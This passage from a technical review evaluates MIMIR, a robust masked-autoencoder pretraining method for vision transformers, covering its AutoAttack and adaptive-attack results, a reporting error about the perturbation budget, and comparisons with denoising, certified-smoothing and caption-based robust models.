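| ViT-B | 4.44 | 3.32 | 1.01 | 2.13 |
| ConViT-T | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.99 | 3.92 |
| ConViT-S | 3.46 | 3.66 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| ConViT-B | 3.50 | 3.37 | 1.26 | 1.39 |

MIMIR's average lead over the plain masked autoencoder is 3.2 points under PGD and 3.4 under AutoAttack. In the three networks where MIMIR loses more accuracy than the autoencoder when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack, the difference is at most 0.26 points. These results are the best available evidence that the gains are real.

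AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the MIMIR models by 3 to 4 points more than PGD does because it uses other losses and search methods. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowers their accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so more steps alone would not have closed the gap.

The fine-tuning method can matter much more. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a MIMIR ViT-S with MART, its accuracy fell from 50.75% under 100-step PGD to 39.92% under AutoAttack. For the ViT-B, MART gave higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training under PGD (60.16% against 57.87%) but slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (54.27% against 54.55%).

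These comparisons measure the combined effect of the attacked inputs and the information penalty. The CIFAR-10 experiment that isolates the penalty used only ten-step PGD, so its gain of 1.3 points still needs to be tested with AutoAttack. In the ImageNet experiment, which used AutoAttack, the gain was also 1.3 points.

### Changes that MIMIR did not train against

MIMIR trains against attackers who may change every number in an image by a small amount. Another common threat model limits the Euclidean length ($\ell_2$ norm) of the perturbation, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few numbers. On a 224 by 224 colour image, for example, an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 lets an attacker change every number by about 1.3/255, or change four numbers from one end of their range to the other.

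On ImageNet, MIMIR's advantage extends beyond the type of attack used in training. Its ViT-B keeps 56.72% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ version of AutoAttack, compared with 52.12% for the ViT-B of Singh, Croce and Hein. This 4.6-point lead is slightly larger than the 4.0-point lead under the type of attack that both models trained against.

This result is less independent than it seems, because models that resist the usual attack also tend to resist $\ell_2$ attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* tested its models with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and reached similar conclusions to those for the usual budget. Comparing MIMIR with models that have a convolutional stem would be a more demanding test. Singh and colleagues found that the stem improves resistance to unseen $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and their ViT-S and ViT-B with a stem are both more robust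 under the usual attack than MIMIR's plain versions.

Xu and colleagues also tested the ViT-B on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. MIMIR reached 57.07%, compared with 53.69% for Singh and colleagues' model. MIMIR was also about two points more accurate on unmodified images, which could account for more than half of this lead.

An average over many corruptions can also hide large failures. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%, even though adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that set. MIMIR's higher average could hide a similar weakness.

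### Two attacks designed for MIMIR

An adaptive attack should exploit whatever is special about a defence. Xu and colleagues try two ideas, each with 100 steps of PGD. The attack they call PGD-MI adds the pretraining penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta; z).$$

Since pretraining pushed the information term down, the attacker pushes it up. The other attack, PGD-feature, ignores the label and moves the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the clean image:

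$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \|f_e(x+\delta) - f_e(x)\|_2 .$$

The table compares both with the standard attacks at a budget of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Dataset and network | 100-step PGD | PGD-MI | PGD-feature | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 56.34% | 56.31% | 78.41% | 53.18% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 57.87% | 57.85% | 80.49% | 54.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ConViT-S | 56.20% | 56.16% | 78.52% | 52.54% |
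| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-S | 26.17% | 26.18% | 57.36% | 22.52% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B | 25.03% | 25.05% | 58.90% | 22.82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ConViT-S | 26.30% | 26.29% | 58.50% | 22.88% |

AutoAttack is the strongest attack in every row. PGD-MI is almost exactly as strong as plain PGD. On CIFAR-10 they differ by at most four images out of 10,000, and on two of the Tiny-ImageNet models PGD-MI is very slightly weaker. Xu and colleagues claim in the NDSS paper's abstract that MIMIR withstands adaptive attacks by an adversary with full knowledge of the defence. These results cannot support such a broad claim, because an attacker with full knowledge would use AutoAttack instead.

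### Why the information term hardly changes the attack

PGD-MI gives the HSIC term the same weight as in pretraining, 0.00001, and the attacker can gain at most 0.00001 from that term. Lowering the model's probability for the true class from 50% to 49.9995% raises the cross-entropy by the same amount, so nearly all of what the attack can gain comes from the ordinary classification loss.

The term matters even less because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. PGD-MI therefore takes a different step from plain PGD only where the term's gradient is larger than the classification gradient and has the opposite sign.

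A thorough evaluation would test a range of weights, including larger ones, but there is little reason to expect much from this attack at any weight. Raising HSIC strengthens the dependence between images and features, which may help the classifier as easily as hurt it. The HSIC penalty is also not used in fine-tuning or in the classifier's decision.

That also limits how much the failure of PGD-MI counts against MIMIR. Adaptive attacks matter most when a defence has a component that blocks standard attacks, such as random noise or a rounding step. MIMIR's finished model has no such component, so the best adaptive attack may be a very thorough standard one.

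### Moving the features in a useless direction

PGD-feature is a much weaker attack than plain PGD, fooling the CIFAR-10 ViT-S on only about one in nine of the images it normally classifies correctly. Feature distance is a poor objective for an attack because features can move a long way without changing the predicted label.

Suppose a classifier has two features and labels an image "dog" when the first is positive and "cat" when it is negative. A picture of a dog has the features $(1, 0)$. Within the budget, an attacker can either lower the first feature by 1.5, which gives $(-0.5, 0)$ and the label "cat", or raise the second by 3, which gives $(1, 3)$ and the label "dog". An attack that maximises distance between features makes the larger change, so it fails to change the label.

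Real networks have far more room for such wasted movement. On CIFAR-10, the last layer of a ViT-S turns 384 numbers into ten scores. The label depends only on the differences between these scores, which depend on at most nine independent directions among the 384. Movement in the other 375 has no effect on the label.

The attacker can correct this by aiming at a wrong class. If $w_k$ is the row of weights that gives the score $z_k$ of class $k$, the attack should maximise

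$$(w_k - w_y)\cdot f_e(x+\delta),$$

which is the difference between the scores of the wrong class and the true class, apart from a constant. Attacking the final features in the right direction is therefore the same as attacking the scores. A feature attack can add something new only at earlier layers, where it could pull the features of a dog towards those of a real photograph of a cat.

### A budget that does not match the numbers

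The preprint also reports adaptive attacks on ImageNet and gives their budget as 4/255, but the numbers appear to be for 2/255. In the adaptive-attack table, the ViT-S scores 54.56% under 20-step PGD. The main ImageNet table gives the same figure for a ViT-S at 2/255, and 40.98% at 4/255. Similarly, the ViT-B scores 55.41% in the adaptive-attack table, while the main table gives 55.42% at 2/255 and 41.26% at 4/255.

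If the budget is 2/255, the preprint reports no results for adaptive attacks at the budget where Xu and colleagues claim to beat earlier work on ImageNet. The figures also match models fine-tuned with one attack step, not the 300-epoch models on which that claim is based.

Mistakes with budgets can also make an attack look too strong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* examines an attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. Their code allowed changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the intended limit of 8/255. Under the intended limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. Researchers can catch such errors by printing the largest change to any pixel value along with the accuracy. AutoAttack's software does this, and an example from Croce and colleagues shows a maximum of 0.03137, which is 8/255.

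### A smooth loss in the wrong place

To show that MIMIR does not rely on gradient masking, Xu and colleagues plot the loss around the trained weights $\theta^*$:

$$f(\alpha,\beta) = L(\theta^* + \alpha\theta_1 + \beta\theta_2).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two directions of change in the weights. The surfaces are smooth for both MIMIR and the models it is compared with. However, an attacker changes the pixels, not the weights, so these plots do not test for gradient masking.

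A network's loss can vary smoothly with its weights even when its gradient with respect to the pixels is useless to an attacker. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Changing a red value by 1, say from 120 to 121, then usually has no effect, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere and plain PGD fails completely. The rounding doesn't depend on the weights, so a plot of the loss over the weights can still be smooth.

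The relevant plot would fix the weights and vary the image along two axes, one in the attack's direction and the other in a random direction. Korshunova and colleagues used plots around test images to find the flat regions in their bottleneck network. A few smooth plots would still prove little about thousands of images, and the AutoAttack results are stronger evidence that MIMIR's gradients are informative.

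### What a more demanding test would include

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to the defence. AutoAttack is therefore a sensible starting point for MIMIR, but a good evaluation would also include attacks tuned to MIMIR itself.

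More random restarts would be an obvious addition because they broke the VIB networks on MNIST. The small drop in accuracy between 20 and 100 PGD steps suggests that extra steps would find few additional adversarial examples, but other starting points might find more.

On ImageNet, the attack should also target more classes. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves 990 of the 999 untried on ImageNet. Those nine are the most promising targets, but for some images another class may be easier to reach.

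Transfer attacks test robustness without relying on the target's gradients. The attacker computes perturbations on another network, the surrogate, and tries them on the target. If these perturbations work better than a direct attack, the target's gradients are misleading. The surrogate should be closely related to the target, because *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* found that adversarial examples transfer less well between different architectures. It also found that adversarially trained models were generally weakest against an attack that accumulates momentum over its steps, whereas normally trained ones were weakest against an attack that randomly varies the input. Its explanation is that a perturbation must be strong against the surrogate as well as transferable.

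For MIMIR, a good surrogate would be a second classifier fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder. This is easy to make because the encoder's weights are public, and fine-tuning changes the early layers slowly, so the two classifiers may share many weaknesses. The surrogate could also help an attacker who has no access to the finished classifier and knows only which encoder its owner started from.

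Testing several perturbation budgets would show whether accuracy falls as the budget grows, as it should. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* uses 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. An evaluation of MIMIR should continue to 128/255, where the grey-image check applies and accuracy must fall to about chance. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* also runs AutoAttack at several budgets, on 1,024 images per model. At that sample size, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to show the shape of the curve but large relative to a gain of 1.3 points.

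Xu and colleagues report results for each adaptive attack separately, but the final score should combine these attacks with AutoAttack. PGD-MI may succeed on some images where AutoAttack fails, so the combined accuracy could be lower than the accuracy under AutoAttack alone.

Any stronger attack also needs to be run on the comparison models, since it will probably lower every score, and MIMIR's advantage shrinks only if MIMIR loses more than they do. On ImageNet, the MIMIR ViT-S leads the model of Singh and colleagues by 103 images, so a new attack would erase that lead only if it caused at least 103 more new errors in MIMIR than in the other model. The gain from the information penalty is smaller, a lead of 63 images over the adversarial MAE. On CIFAR-10, MIMIR and plain masked autoencoders lost nearly the same amount of accuracy between PGD and AutoAttack, which suggests that a stronger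 attack is unlikely to reverse the rankings, but AutoAttack has not been run on an adversarial MAE on that dataset.

### Newer attacks and outside checks

AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of *RobustBench*. However, *Beyond Accuracy* cites earlier work that found AutoAttack's perturbations easy to detect and its results sensitive to image resolution. Easy detection doesn't affect MIMIR's scores, because MIMIR has no detector, but the sensitivity to resolution is a reason not to compare MIMIR's robustness on small CIFAR-10 images directly with its robustness on ImageNet.

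*DASH* (2026) presents a newer meta-attack, which builds adversarial examples by combining existing attacks. It achieves very high success rates against an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model. Its results include measures of how similar the attacked images look to the originals, but an attack can preserve an image's appearance and still change some pixels by more than 8/255. The CIFAR-100 model is also not a vision transformer, so the result does not provide an estimate of how much accuracy MIMIR would lose at its usual budget.

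*RobustBench* provides an outside check on some MIMIR models, because Croce and colleagues aim to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. In the April 2025 release, MIMIR's Swin-L was still listed at the 59.68% that Xu and colleagues report, so no stronger attack had lowered its entry by then. That release does not include the plain ViT-B or the CIFAR-10 models, where MIMIR's gains are clearer. Xu and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so other researchers can run the missing tests without repeating the pretraining.

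## Can masked pretraining be made robust without an information term?

Several groups have tried to make masked pretraining robust without penalising mutual information. Some train on noisy or attacked images, and others clean the input before classifying it. Gaussian noise gives the best results without adversarial fine-tuning. It can also provide a mathematical guarantee, though for smaller perturbations than the usual ImageNet budget allows. The most robust of the newer models learns from captions and uses no masking.

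### A fragile starting point

A plain masked autoencoder is a poor starting point for a robust classifier if it is fine-tuned only on clean images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, ICCV 2023) compares five ways of training a ViT-B for ImageNet. Two of them, BEiT and PeCo, also hide patches, but they predict a visual token from a fixed list for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. MoCo v3 learns by matching altered copies of the same image.

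| Pretraining | Natural accuracy | 20-step PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The masked autoencoder is the least robust of the five models at 0.5/255, but none of them has useful robustness, because AutoAttack defeats all five at 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet perturbation budget.

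Huang and colleagues attribute the masked autoencoder's weak robustness to its pixel target. A model has to learn fine texture (an image's medium and high frequencies) to predict pixels, and most attacks change that texture. When they filtered it out, the masked autoencoder lost more accuracy than the other models. They also pretrained one with an extra loss that compares images through another network's features, and its accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 9.3%. Fine-tuning may also contribute to the weakness, because masked autoencoders often get higher learning rates in their pretrained layers. MIMIR reconstructs pixels too, so training on attacked inputs may partly repair a weakness that a different target would avoid.

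### Attacked images in pretraining only

The same researchers tested what amounts to an adversarial MAE followed by ordinary fine-tuning. At 1/255, its accuracy was 8.4% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. This is consistent with MIMIR's results without adversarial fine-tuning.

AEMIM also attacks images during pretraining and then fine-tunes on clean ones, but it is mainly meant to improve features. The model learns to reconstruct an image both from its clean patches and from attacked ones. Attacked images pass through their own normalisation layers, which Xiang and colleagues discard after pretraining so that the perturbations do not distort how the encoder processes clean images. The attack takes two steps within a budget of 2/255.

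AEMIM mostly improves robustness to unusual or damaged photographs. A ViT-B trained with AEMIM for 800 epochs reached 38.0% accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, compared with 35.9% for a masked autoencoder trained for 1,600 epochs. Its corruption error on ImageNet-C was also lower, at 49.3 compared with 51.7. Under 20-step PGD at about 0.5/255, its accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 11.9%, and both models' accuracy fell quickly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

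Xiang and colleagues also used the one-step attack at budgets up to 8/255. At 8/255, AEMIM scored 32.1% and the masked autoencoder 33.0%. Both models scored lower under PGD at a sixteenth of that budget, so the one-step attack is too weak to be informative here. Xiang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

### Learned patterns at test time

Huang and colleagues' own defence leaves the masked autoencoder unchanged and alters its input. They sort the training images into 1,000 clusters by their encoder features and learn one pattern per cluster that lowers the classification loss. At test time, the method finds the cluster nearest to the image and adds that cluster's pattern to the image's medium and high frequencies. This is meant to fill the frequencies that an attacker would use. The method then classifies both the original and the altered image and adds up the scores.

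At 1/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 1.9% to 69.3%, while natural accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Under AutoAttack, this defence's accuracy was 15.9%, 53 points lower than under PGD. MIMIR's CIFAR-10 models lost 3 to 4 points between the two attacks.

Part of the gap arises because the choice of cluster has no usable gradient, so the main attack did not account for how a perturbation might change that choice. When Huang and colleagues made the choice differentiable, accuracy fell to 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack. They argue that the remaining robustness proves the gradients are not obfuscated, but a 40-point difference between two attacks is a typical sign of obfuscation.

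The patterns may also help reveal the label. Because the training used labels, a pattern for a cluster of mostly dogs could raise the scores for dogs. An adaptive attacker would then try to push the image into another cluster, so even 15.9% may be too high.

The defence doesn't depend on masked pretraining either. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the network pretrained with labels from 0.1% to 11.9%.

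### Noise instead of masks

Noisy image modelling replaces the mask with Gaussian noise on every pixel, and the model learns to recover the clean image. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the decoder, which other methods discard, and uses it as a defence. The defence adds fresh noise to each incoming image, removes it with the pretrained encoder and decoder, and passes the result to a separate classifier trained on denoised clean images, without any attacks.

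The noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 70 or 140 on the scale from 0 to 255. The larger value is 35 times the size of a 4/255 perturbation, so the noise should overwhelm the perturbation, and the decoder should then remove both. The table gives results for a ViT-B on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Pretraining and defence | Natural accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, no defence | 83.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
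| Noisy image modelling, no defence | 82.58% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| Noisy image modelling, denoising with $\sigma = 70$ | 78.68% | 34.61% | 23.24% |
| Noisy image modelling, denoising with $\sigma = 140$ | 70.69% | 39.82% | 33.70% |
| Masked autoencoder, adversarial training | 69.67% | 39.65% | 34.56% |
| Noisy image modelling, adversarial training | 69.28% | 39.97% | 34.84% |

All the robustness in the denoising rows comes from the denoiser, since the pretrained features alone give none. Replacing masks with noise makes almost no difference when adversarial training follows, as the last two rows differ by only 14 of 5,000 test images.

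With $\sigma = 140$, the denoiser nearly matches adversarial training, and changing $\sigma$ adjusts the trade-off between robustness and natural accuracy without retraining. But the adversarial training in this comparison lasted only 20 epochs. The ViT-B of Singh and colleagues, trained for 300 epochs, reached 50.30%, and You and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not match such recent work.

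An attack that ignored the denoiser would make this defence look much stronger than it is. You et al. call their attacks white-box, but their main paper does not state whether the gradients passed through the denoiser as well as the classifier. They seem to have, because AutoAttack cut accuracy to 33.70%. If the perturbation had targeted the classifier alone, noise 35 times larger should have masked it and left accuracy near 70%.

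They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages gradients over several draws of the noise, but even this may not be strong enough. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based purifiers, which also add and remove noise. They prefer PGD with 200 steps, exact gradients through the whole pipeline and an average over the randomness.

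Their own purifier exploits the fragility of masked models. They found that attacked images disrupt a masked autoencoder's attention and raise its reconstruction error. The purifier therefore runs PGD in reverse, changing the image step by step to lower that error, and then passes it to an ordinary classifier. The finding also slightly supports MIMIR's choice of pretraining attack, because it suggests that attacks on labels and attacks on reconstruction have something in common.

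On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the version with a masked autoencoder scored 40.65% under AutoAttack and 40.53% under the long PGD attack. Dou and colleagues got their best result with MaskDiT, a masked diffusion model that they also fine-tuned with a classification loss. It scored 75.83% under AutoAttack but 62.13% under PGD, so AutoAttack alone would have overstated its robustness by almost 14 points. They tested on only 512 images, so the standard error is about 2 points. Purification is also slow, taking about a second per ImageNet image with the masked autoencoder on one GPU.

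Chen and Lu (2025) propose another masked purifier in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, but they test it only against attackers who do not take the purifier into account. Their results therefore cannot show that it is robust against the white-box attackers that MIMIR assumes.

### What a certified radius guarantees

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for a stronger attack with a proof. It turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$ that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

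$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the correct class and $p_B$ the probability of the most likely wrong one. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues (2019) states that no perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and $R$ is the certified radius.

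The proof works because a perturbation only moves the centre of the noise. If the correct class wins with probability $p_A$, a shift of length $r$ can lower that probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, for any network. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a probability of 90%, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves at least 75%. The probability cannot fall to one half until the length reaches 0.64. The guarantee covers every attack within the radius. Certified accuracy, the share of images that $g$ classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size, is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper limit.

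*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) notes that smoothing an ordinary classifier gives very small certified radii, and it puts a denoiser in front of the classifier to increase them. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, build the denoising into the encoder instead. Their denoising masked autoencoder (DMAE) adds noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ (for pixel values from 0 to 1), hides 75% of the patches and reconstructs the whole clean image. Fine-tuning uses noisy labelled images and rewards consistent predictions across draws of the noise, and no stage of training uses adversarial attacks.

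The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images. The earlier system, by Carlini and colleagues, combines a diffusion model with a BEiT classifier.

| Model | Parameters | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 857 million | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DMAE, ViT-B | 87 million | 69.6% | 57.9% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| DMAE, ViT-L | 304 million | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

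Each entry uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single model achieves all the results in a row. With $\sigma = 1$, the ViT-B certifies 22.5% of images at a radius of 3.0, but it classifies only 58.0% of unperturbed images correctly. With $\sigma = 0.25$, it classifies 78.1% of unperturbed images correctly but certifies none at a radius of 1.0.

That zero results from a limit of the sampling. Wu and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accept a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, they can conclude only that the true probability is at least 99.93%, so the largest radius they can certify is $3.2\sigma$, or 0.8.

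Wu and colleagues also tested the pretrained features by freezing the encoder and training only a new classification layer. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 45.3% with DMAE and 13.3% with a plain masked autoencoder. DMAE's features therefore resist noise, but the test does not show how much of this advantage would remain after fine-tuning the whole network.

The radii are small compared with the perturbations in MIMIR's tests. Changing all 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table, 3.0. A radius of 3.0 covers a change of about 2/255 to every number, and a radius of 0.5 covers only about a third of 1/255.

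### Robustness from captions

CLIP learns by matching images with their captions, so it can classify an image without further training by picking the class whose description fits best. This is called zero-shot classification. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version called ΔCLIP from scratch on images altered to make the model match them with the wrong captions. As with AdvXL, most of the training used small images, but it still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

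ΔCLIP reached 74.8% accuracy on natural ImageNet images and 60.0% under two automatic PGD attacks at 4/255, each with 100 steps. The best earlier model, an ordinary CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 42.5%. The gap was far wider on a dataset of car models, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% and the best fine-tuned model 12.7%. On satellite images, ΔCLIP scored 5.0%, below the best fine-tuned model's 11.1%. ΔCLIP is a larger network, so the training method does not explain the whole difference.

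ΔCLIP needs no adversarial fine-tuning because its pretraining attack already targets the matching step that it later uses to classify. A masked autoencoder, by contrast, has no classifier to attack until fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also found that starting with a robust image encoder can determine whether later adversarial training works. They tested this on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using CLIP's image encoder. Adversarial training failed completely with ordinary CLIP, but with ΔCLIP it raised accuracy on a question-answering test at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%.

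Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images with captions from the web takes less compute. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with one million pairs. The model's average accuracy under AutoAttack across 14 datasets was 37.74% at 1/255, compared with 33.89% for the best earlier method tested, but it fell to 3.98% at 4/255. Another earlier method, TGA-ZSR, scored 37.93% under PGD and 0.07% under AutoAttack, which shows that misleading PGD results still occur in recent work.

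One of the extra penalties is relevant to MIMIR. It directly pulls the features of an attacked image towards those of its clean version, a comparison that is not part of HSIC. Added on its own, it raised natural accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% but did little for robustness in this setting, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 34.94% to 35.01%. A similar penalty on the model's predictions raised the AutoAttack figure to 37.40%.

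Better captions may help too. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that describing an object's properties as well as naming it further improves zero-shot robustness.

None of these caption-based methods uses masking or penalises information about the input. For a batch of $N$ pairs, $\log N$ minus their matching loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between images and captions, so minimising the loss raises this bound instead. Training on attacked images therefore raises a lower bound on the information those images still share with their captions, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues proposed.

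### Which results can be compared?

The table lists the strongest test for each method, with MIMIR for reference. Results are for ImageNet unless the table names another dataset.

| Method | What changes | Adversarial fine-tuning? | Strongest test and result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image modelling, ViT-B | Noise replaces masks, and a denoiser cleans the input | No | AutoAttack for randomised defences, 4/255: 33.70% | Attack |
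| DMAE, ViT-B | Noise and masks in pretraining, then a vote over noisy copies | No | Certified radius of 1.0: 57.9% | Proof, with a 0.1% chance of error per image |
| Frequency patterns, ViT-B | Learned patterns added to the input | No | AutoAttack, 1/255: 15.9% | Attack |
| AEMIM, ViT-B | Attacked images as a second pretraining task | No | 20-step PGD, about 0.5/255: 16.0% | Attack |
| AMRM-Pure with a masked autoencoder | Input adjusted to lower the reconstruction error | No | 200-step PGD on CIFAR-10, 8/255: 40.53% | Attack |
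| ΔCLIP, ViT-H | Attacked images with captions, no masks | No | Two automatic PGD attacks, 4/255: 60.0% | Attack |
| CLIP fine-tuned on web captions, ViT-B | Attacked images with captions, no masks | Yes | AutoAttack on 14 other datasets, 1/255: 37.74% | Attack |
| MIMIR, ViT-B | Attacked images and an information penalty | Yes | AutoAttack, 4/255: 54.28% | Attack |

Noisy image modelling is the closest match to MIMIR, with the same type of network, dataset, budget and number of test images. MIMIR leads by more than 20 points, but its classifier was trained on attacked images for 300 epochs, while the classifier used after the denoiser was not trained on any. Most of that lead may therefore come from adversarial fine-tuning, so the adversarial MAE is still the better test of the information term.

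ΔCLIP's 60.0% is close to the 59.68% of MIMIR's Swin-L, but ΔCLIP was tested with only part of AutoAttack, on 1,000 images, and was trained on web captions instead of ImageNet labels. The results at 1/255 or less cannot be ranked against those at 4/255, because accuracy can fall steeply in between, as it did for the fine-tuned CLIP. DMAE's certified accuracy cannot be compared directly with any of these results, because it is a lower bound for a different kind of perturbation.
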